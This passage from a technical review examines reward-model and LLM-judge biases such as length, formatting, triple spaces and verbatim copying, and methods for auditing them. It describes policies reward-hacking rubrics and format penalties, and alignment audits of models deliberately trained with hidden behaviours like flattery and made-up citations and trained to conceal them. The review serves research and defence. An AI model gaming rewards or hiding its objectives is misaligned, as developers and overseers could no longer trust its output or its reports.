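where π_start is the starting policy and β sets the cost of drifting from it. Suppose that 40% of a policy's answers are long and hedged, 40% short and confident, 10% long and confident, and 10% short and hedged. Half of them are confident. A length penalty then halves the weight of every long answer. The four weights become 20, 40, 5 and 10, which add up to 75, and the share of confident answers rises to 45/75, or 60%.

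If all four kinds of answer had started at 25%, the share of confident answers would have stayed at 50%. The reward model and the penalty are the same in both cases, so any benchmark that scores a fixed set of answers gives the same result.

Lamparth and colleagues prove a more general version of this. They sort the possible outcomes by what happens to the policy's true quality and to the surface features that the developer did not target:

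| True quality | Other surface features unchanged | Another surface feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No useful effect | Bias substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

In their theorem, the same correction has a different outcome for each of four constructed starting policies: successful mitigation, contaminated success, substitution or overcorrection. Every score computed on the fixed test answers is the same in all four cases, even if the tester knows the true quality of each answer. The theorem doesn't show that such cases are common, but the researchers also cite a 2024 comparison in which the reward model with the best RewardBench score trained the weakest policy.

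A second theorem states that measuring quality and the other features under the policies trained before and after the correction is enough to identify the outcome. This is almost true by definition, since those measurements define the outcome categories. The theorem also assumes that the developer can measure true quality and has listed the relevant features.

Developers should use the corrected reward model to select answers or briefly train a policy, then measure the quality of the resulting answers along with at least their length, confidence and sycophancy. They should do this with at least two starting policies of different origins, and report how much the correction changed the scale of the rewards.

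Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections and found that none met this standard. Five reduced true quality in at least one setting. Twelve improved the policy but didn't report enough about other features to rule out substitution, and the other thirteen didn't measure the policy's true quality. None measured the policy's confidence. Corrections with missing evidence may still have worked, but their benchmark gains aren't enough to show it.

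Length can also be linked to sycophancy. The researchers collected 14,375 answers from eight models to Reddit posts by people whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that endorsed the poster's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the post. A length penalty could therefore favour endorsement, although sycophancy didn't increase in the researchers' own training run.

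*BiasReducer* comes fairly close to the recommended test. It used the edited Mistral reward model to select answers from two policies, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and to train both with GRPO. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the results less verbose and less sycophantic, at about the same quality. *BiasReducer* didn't have Claude rate confidence, the feature that grew in the length experiment.

### Rubrics and format penalties under optimisation

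Gaebler and colleagues put much weaker pressure on their policies. They generated a fixed set of candidate answers, picked the highest-reward answer for each prompt, and fine-tuned the policy on those answers. In reinforcement learning, a policy can keep searching for new ways to raise its reward, and they leave open how their rubric would hold up under that pressure.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a policy using one model to check its answers against a rubric, then evaluated the results with three judges from different model families. When the rubric left out important kinds of failure, judges that used it preferred the trained policy, while judges without it preferred the original model. The policy had improved mainly on completeness and on criteria that require something to be present, but its factual correctness,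 relevance and conciseness had declined. A policy can meet a criterion such as "mentions the side effects" by adding a sentence, so a rubric that never mentions length can still reward longer answers unless something else in it counts against extra text.

Penalising bad formatting can also worsen another shortcut, word-for-word copying. In *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer*, Nagori (2026) trained models for retrieval-augmented generation, where a model answers a question using documents that a search has found. The reward came from word-based measures that take little compute and stood in for an LLM judge's criteria. In a controlled comparison with six matched random seeds, policies trained with a format penalty had a copying rate of 0.99, compared with 0.27 for policies trained with only a separate step called cleaning. Copying presumably satisfies a format rule easily and scores well on overlap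 with the documents.

The copying lowered accuracy. On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, policies trained with the pipeline's own trainer averaged 21% accuracy, compared with 51% for the original models. Across twelve retrained policies, those that copied more tended to be less accurate (correlation −0.74). Accuracy fell when copied text replaced the answer, but the answer remained intact when a policy stated it before copying.

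A judge that checks only whether an answer agrees with its documents would rate the copied text as highly faithful. One such measure also returned no score for 28–41% of the answers from policies that copied heavily, compared with 4–7% for the original models, so its averages left out many of the affected answers.

Nagori's reward gave direct credit for overlap between answer and documents, which makes it easier to exploit than a learned reward model. The result therefore shows how badly a penalty can backfire, but not how often this happens in RLHF. Similarly, *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) reports that policies use copying to exploit rewards that check each statement in a long answer against its sources, and that common defences only move the exploit elsewhere.

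If each penalty can encourage a new shortcut, developers may have to keep looking for shortcuts throughout training. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) builds this search into training. A language model regularly compares the policy's higher- and lower-scoring answers and lists flaws that appear only in the higher-scoring ones. It skips flaws that already have a penalty and can return an empty list, which makes the method less likely to penalise real quality. The method still depends on that model detecting the flaw. If the model also favours headings, as the reward model does, it may not list them as a flaw.

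### Scores or internal checks?

The experiments with rewritten pairs, rubrics and length penalties measured only rewards and answers. *BiasReducer* uses the reward model's final vectors to find its edits, but evaluates the edits by accuracy and by the answers of the resulting policies. SARM comes closest to an internal check because changing the weight of its safety feature is a causal intervention, but there is no equivalent test for a surface cue. These results therefore can't show whether better training stops the early layers from detecting a cue or changes how later layers use it.

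The detectors probably survive, since the six reward models that Sun and colleagues examined had similar ones despite quite different levels of formatting bias.

A developer could test this by comparing a reward model before and after fine-tuning on balanced pairs. Both versions would score answers that differ only in Markdown. The developer would measure how strongly the double-asterisk features in layers 0 to 3 respond and how much the reward changes when those features are removed. If the features still respond but removing them no longer affects the reward, training has changed how the network uses the cue. If they no longer respond, training may have changed the detectors themselves, but the developer would first have to check that the SAE still fits the retrained model.

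## How can an audit find cues nobody has listed?

Tests for surface bias usually start from a list of biases. JudgeBiasBench, the benchmark in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026), covers twelve, including length, position and sycophancy. A judge can do well on all twelve and still be biased by something else, such as the spacing between words.

To find an unlisted cue, an auditor has to come up with candidates and check which ones change the score. Christian and colleagues did both at once by scoring every token in the vocabulary, but that is feasible only for very short answers.

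### Checking a suspected cue by rewriting twice

The simplest check compares the average reward of answers that have the cue with the average of those that don't. But the two groups usually differ in other ways. If the negative film reviews in a dataset also contain more typos, a reward model that penalises only typos will seem to penalise negativity.

For a closer comparison, a language model can rewrite each answer to change only the cue, but rewriters change other things too. GPT-4o, for example, nearly always corrects typos, whatever the instruction. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) get around this in *RATE* by rewriting each answer twice. The first rewrite switches the cue to its opposite, and the second switches it back. They then compare the two rewrites with each other rather than with the original. Both rewrites have corrected typos, so the corrections don't affect the comparison.

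Let Re(y, 1) be a rewrite of answer y that has the attribute, and Re(y, 0) a rewrite that lacks it. For an answer that originally has the attribute, the estimated effect is

R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0))

and for an answer that originally lacks it,

R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0))

The average over all answers estimates how much the reward would change if the attribute changed and nothing else did.

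The researchers first tested the method on a case with a known result. They chose an attribute that shouldn't matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel, and added typos only to the reviews that start with one. They then scored all the reviews with FsfairX. The table shows two of them.

| Review | Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| With typos | Vowel, −7.6 | Consonant, −5.6 | Vowel, −5.6 |
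| Without typos | Consonant, −5.2 | Vowel, −5.2 | Consonant, −5.1 |

Comparing the two originals suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2.4 points. Comparing each original with its first rewrite gives −2.0 for one review and 0 for the other, or −1.0 on average. Comparing the two rewrites of each review gives 0 and −0.1, an average of −0.05, close to the true effect of about zero.

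The second review also shows how a change in content can cancel out. GPT-4o changed "My girlfriend" to "An ex-girlfriend" and then to "My ex-girlfriend", so she is an ex in both texts that the method compares.

Over the whole dataset, the first two estimates grew more negative as the researchers added typos, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero. They also tested the effect of length on a sentiment classifier, whose scores should not depend on length. The naive estimate tracked the correlation between length and positive reviews that they had built into the data, while the double-rewrite estimate again stayed near zero.

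### How the naive estimate misled

On several leading reward models of 2024, the naive estimate gave much larger effects than double rewriting for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that length bias may be mainly an artefact of naive comparisons. They also looked at a reward model that NCSOFT designed to correct several biases in FsfairX, including length bias. Judging by double rewriting, the new model reduced length bias less than the naive estimate indicates, and it may have started to penalise complexity.

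The suggestion about length is probably overstated. In RM-Bench, the best reward model of that year often preferred a wrong answer to a correct one if the wrong answer was longer or better formatted, and a flawed average can't explain that. Still, the result behind the suggestion is a good reason to distrust raw correlations between length and reward, which length calibration tries to remove entirely.

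The rewriting errors cancel under two assumptions. The rewriter has to make the same kinds of unintended change in both directions, and these changes have to affect the reward equally whether or not the attribute is present. Length may violate the first assumption. Suppose that GPT-4o adds a new fact whenever it lengthens an answer, and that the reward model gives 0.5 points for it. The longer rewrite contains the fact and the shorter one doesn't, so the method counts those 0.5 points as an effect of length. If GPT-4o had added padding instead, the estimate might have been negative, so the result applies only to one rewriter's way of making answers longer.

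Double rewriting is cheap, at about $60 for 25,000 film reviews, and it needs only the reward model's scores. But an auditor has to name the attribute before testing it.

### Candidates from high-scoring answers

In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) had a language model name the cues. They audited the Llama-based 8B model from the Skywork-V2 series. For each of 20 topics, they collected answers from several open models, scored them, and asked a language model which features were more common in the high-scoring answers. They didn't tell it they were looking for biases, because it might then have listed biases it had read about.

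To test a candidate feature, another model makes two small rewrites of the same answer, one with the feature and one without. Since both texts are rewrites, errors common to both cancel out, much as in double rewriting. A candidate counts as a bias if the reward model prefers the version with the feature and Claude Sonnet 4.5 prefers the version without it. The search keeps the most promising candidates, generates variations on them, and repeats the test.

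The strangest result came from questions about the assistant's political opinions. One of the sampled answers happened to contain a typo, and the search developed the idea over three rounds:

| Round | Feature | Change in reward | How often Claude preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Spelling or typographical errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| 1 | Repeated words | −0.76 | 0% |
| 2 | Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 22% |
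| 3 | Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

Triple spaces change no words, so they are about as pure a surface cue as there is, and few people would have thought to list them. The reward model favoured them on more than half, but not all, of the conversational topics that called for plain text.

Seventeen candidates from 7 topics reached the final test, where three rewriters from different companies produced the pairs. Ten candidates held up for both the reward model and Claude. Many of the 17 concern content more than appearance, such as quotations attributed to officials in answers to questions about made-up events. The search can find a real bias but describe it too narrowly. The quotations led the researchers to test invented details in general, which raised the reward by 2.52 points, although Claude preferred the versions containing them only 16% of the time.

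The researchers also checked seven familiar formatting cues. On a broad mixture of prompts, the reward model favoured only bold type, but on requests for how-to guides it also favoured lists. An audit that averages over all kinds of prompts can therefore miss a cue that matters for one kind.

The search uses Claude's judgments in place of human ones, so it discards any cue that Claude favors as much as the reward model does. Soumik found that Claude Sonnet 4, an earlier model, strongly preferred Markdown to equivalent prose. If Sonnet 4.5 has the same preference, the search would miss a Markdown bias in the reward model, however large.

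*RewardExplainer* also generates its own candidates, but tests them on two different answers. It adds the candidate behaviour to the lower-scoring answer, where the reward should rise, and removes it from the higher-scoring one, where the reward should fall. Requiring both results helps filter out meaningless candidates. If the rewriter also fixes typos, for example, the reward rises in both cases, so a meaningless candidate might pass the first test but would tend to fail the second. For FsfairX, 35.6% of GPT-4o's candidates passed both tests. A 4B model trained on the results of such tests still reached only 48.4%.

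In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang find failures without using named attributes. They use the reward model to steer text generation towards answers that it scores wrongly. Someone still has to work out which cue those answers have in common.

### Candidates from a judge's own mistakes

*BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for unlisted biases in LLM judges. It starts with seven known biases and pairs of answers from RewardBench. A larger "teacher" model, Qwen2.5-72B, rewrites each rejected answer so that it appeals to one of the known biases. The judge then compares the answers and explains its choice.

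The method collects the judge's wrong decisions and asks the judge to explain its faulty reasoning further, which tends to produce more mistakes. The teacher reads these explanations, names the bias that seems to underlie each one, and merges duplicates. To confirm a candidate bias, the teacher rewrites all the wrong answers in a second benchmark, JudgeBench, to exploit that bias. If the judge's error rate rises, the method adds the bias to the list and starts the next round from the longer list. The researchers ran up to four rounds.

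An audit of seven judges confirmed between 14 and 48 biases in each. Two examples are a preference for new or unusual information and a preference for answers that repeat the source text exactly over answers that are equally correct. On average, the confirmed biases raised the error rate by 6.9 percentage points, and by 11.1 points in maths.

The counts are less reliable than the general finding, because any increase in errors confirms a candidate. Suppose a rewrite appeals to no bias but confuses the judge enough to make 10% of its verdicts random. A judge that was wrong 41.7% of the time, as Llama-3.1-8B was, would now be wrong 42.5% of the time, and the candidate would be confirmed. The count also depends on the teacher, since Qwen2.5-72B found 29 biases in the same Llama judge and GPT-OSS-20B found 9. However, random verdicts alone can't push an error rate above 50%, and Llama's average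 rose to 52.5%, so some of its biases are probably real.

When a strong model rewrites a wrong answer, it may also make the answer more convincing in ways unrelated to the named bias. Lai and colleagues checked that the rewrites rarely turned wrong answers into right ones, but they don't report a control in which the teacher rewrites the answers without adding a bias.

Many of the new biases may also be length bias in another form. To test this, the researchers shortened the rewritten RewardBench answers to roughly their original length. The table gives error rates in per cent.

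| Judge | Original answers | Rewritten | Rewritten, then cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.9 | 46.4 | 27.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 34.7 | 54.7 | 36.1 |

Cutting the answers shorter removed 86% of the increase in error rates for Llama and 93% for Mistral. Because some of the increase remains, Lai and colleagues conclude that length isn't the key to it. These figures overstate the role of length, since cutting an answer also removes part of the added appeal and leaves the text unfinished, but they hardly support that conclusion.

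The method's proposals also depend partly on what judges write about their own verdicts. *The Silent Judge* found that judges rarely mention the label that changed their choice. If a judge's explanation cites the content when triple spaces caused the choice, the teacher may never propose spacing as a cue.

The biases seem to carry over to other models. The researchers used ten biases from the smallest judge, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to build a harder benchmark, JudgeBench-Pro, on which GPT-4o was wrong 74.7% of the time. They kept only pairs that another strong judge, Qwen3-32B, had got wrong in both orders, so this figure is weak evidence of how often GPT-4o errs in ordinary use. The best of the five models they tested was wrong 20.4% of the time.

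### Candidates from disagreements with people

*Auditing the Judge*, a November 2026 preprint from Microsoft and Yonsei University, uses human judgments where Wang and colleagues used Claude. Its method, HUB-J, looks for features that could explain why a judge and people chose different answers, then measures each feature on pairs where they chose the same answer. The judge's original verdict on those pairs is probably right, so a reversal after a change in presentation is probably a mistake.

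According to EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* (2026), the researchers drew on 1,830 unanimous mismatches between people and models from five public datasets. They compared five features:

| Feature added by rewriting | Mean share of verdicts reversed |
|---|---|
| Comprehensive list | 28.6% |
| Focus on implementation | 19.6% |
| Professional tone | 15.4% |
| Technical jargon | 8.3% |
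| Narrative structure | 7.9% |

The rates for the five features average 16.0%. The article's subheading gives that average as 28.6%, which is the rate for lists alone. GPT-4o reversed its verdict in 39.4% of the list rewrites. In a separate test, changing the length of an answer reversed 36.6% of GPT-4o's verdicts.

Judges sometimes change their verdicts for no clear reason, so part of each rate is noise. The 7.9% for narrative structure is a rough estimate of that noise, since that rewrite probably disturbs the text at least as much as a list does. The list effect is well above it, but may not be due to format alone. A "comprehensive" list can include points that the original answer left out, and a judge could reasonably reward those.

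HUB-J also corrects verdicts without retraining the judge. It estimates each feature's effect with a regression and subtracts it. This corrected about 31.8% of the shifts that the biases had caused.

*Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) uses a language model to list the differences between pairs of programs and merge them into rubric items, such as how thoroughly the code handles errors. The researchers then fit one model to the developers' choices and another to each judge's, using the same items. An item with more weight for the judge than for the developers is a candidate bias. The researchers don't edit the programs to test each item's effect, so the weights have the same weakness as the naive estimate. If programs with more comments also tend to be longer, and length isn't on the rubric, a bias towards length will look like a bias towards comments.

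Human judgments can also help to tell a shared preference from an excessive one, as they did for Markdown in Soumik's small comparison.

### When the auditors don't know what was planted

With all these methods, if nobody knows which biases a model has, nobody can say how many the audit missed. One solution is to plant a fault and see whether auditors find it. Marks and colleagues did this at Anthropic in 2025 with a model trained to exploit biases in a reward model, and rated each technique by how much it helped to diagnose the problem. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) describes their exercise as the origin of the alignment audit, an investigation into whether a seemingly well-behaved model has a hidden objective.

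Two of their techniques exploit the format in which chat models receive text. In one, the auditor has the model write the user's next message, in case it contains information the model has learned to keep out of its answers. In the other, the auditor removes the chat format and has the model continue plain text. Both work without access to the model's activations but require more control over the input than an ordinary chat window allows.

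A single planted fault can't show which techniques work in general. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of a 70B Llama model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or made-up citations, and then trained them not to admit it. An investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each version 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each run with ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

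| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Plain-text continuation, with many generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's message, with many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of the answer, with many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Without an auxiliary model to generate the prompts, the first three tools did no better than ordinary chat. A large and varied set of inputs mattered more than the technique.

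Tools that read or change activations helped only with some models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker of two kinds of training against confession. They made almost no difference on models trained on examples of the behaviour. SAEs and the logit lens gave little benefit anywhere.

It's unclear from these results how useful internal tools would be for finding surface cues. The SAE tool showed the investigator features from 50 generic prompts, which may never have triggered a behaviour that appears only in certain situations. But length and formatting are present in nearly every answer, so generic prompts should be enough to reveal them. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that the investigator often failed to use good evidence it had. The most successful tools need a model that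 writes text, so they could work on an LLM judge but not on a standard reward model.

### Access, cost and causal evidence

The methods differ most in where their candidates come from and in how well they test them.

| Method | Source of candidates | Access | Main cost | Evidence of a causal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RATE | The auditor | Scores | Two rewrites per answer | Strong if rewriting errors cancel |
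| Wang and colleagues | High-scoring answers | Scores | Rewrites and a second judge in every round | Strong for the cues that pass, if the rewrites are clean |
| BiasScope | The judge's mistakes | Verdicts and explanations | A rewritten test set for every candidate | Weak, since any rise in errors counts |
| *Auditing the Judge* | Disagreements with people | Verdicts | Human labels and rewrites | Moderate, since rewrites may add content |
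| Internal features | Activations | The model's weights | An SAE that fits the model, and time to interpret it | None until someone intervenes |

Rewriting costs little. Confirming 48 biases on about 600 pairs takes roughly 29,000 rewrites, and Reber and colleagues paid $60 for 50,000. Lai and colleagues still considered their full procedure too expensive for closed models, because the judge also has to evaluate and explain thousands of comparisons. Human labels cost more, although an auditor can often reuse public datasets. Mukherjee and Sitaram's surface-confound score can be computed from just human labels and answer lengths, but it can't reveal any cue other than length.

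### What internal inspection adds to rewriting

Xu and colleagues point out that most studies of biased judges change the input and measure the score. Finding which layers detect a cue, or where it affects the judgment, requires access to the activations.

Inspecting a model's internals can also suggest candidate cues that no language model would propose from reading the answers. The 2024 study of the GPT-J reward model found that model's penalty for web addresses this way. But some of the features the study identified failed on new answers, so a candidate found inside the model needs the same rewriting test as any other, preferably in both directions.

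Xu and colleagues were able to predict from activations which scores a known cue would lower, so activations could also help an auditor find the answers most worth checking.

Inspecting the reward model might also show whether two candidate cues are the same cue. Invented quotations and other invented details could affect the reward through the same features or through separate ones. An auditor could find the features that respond to invented quotations, remove them, and measure whether the bonus for other invented details also shrinks.

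Triple spaces would be a good case for combining the two approaches. The pairs already exist, their words are identical, and the change in reward is known. An auditor could look for features in layers 0 to 3 that respond to the extra spaces, remove them, and measure how much of the 0.41-point bonus disappears. Removing equally active random features would serve as a control. Patching at successively deeper layers would then show at which layer information about the spacing reaches the last token.
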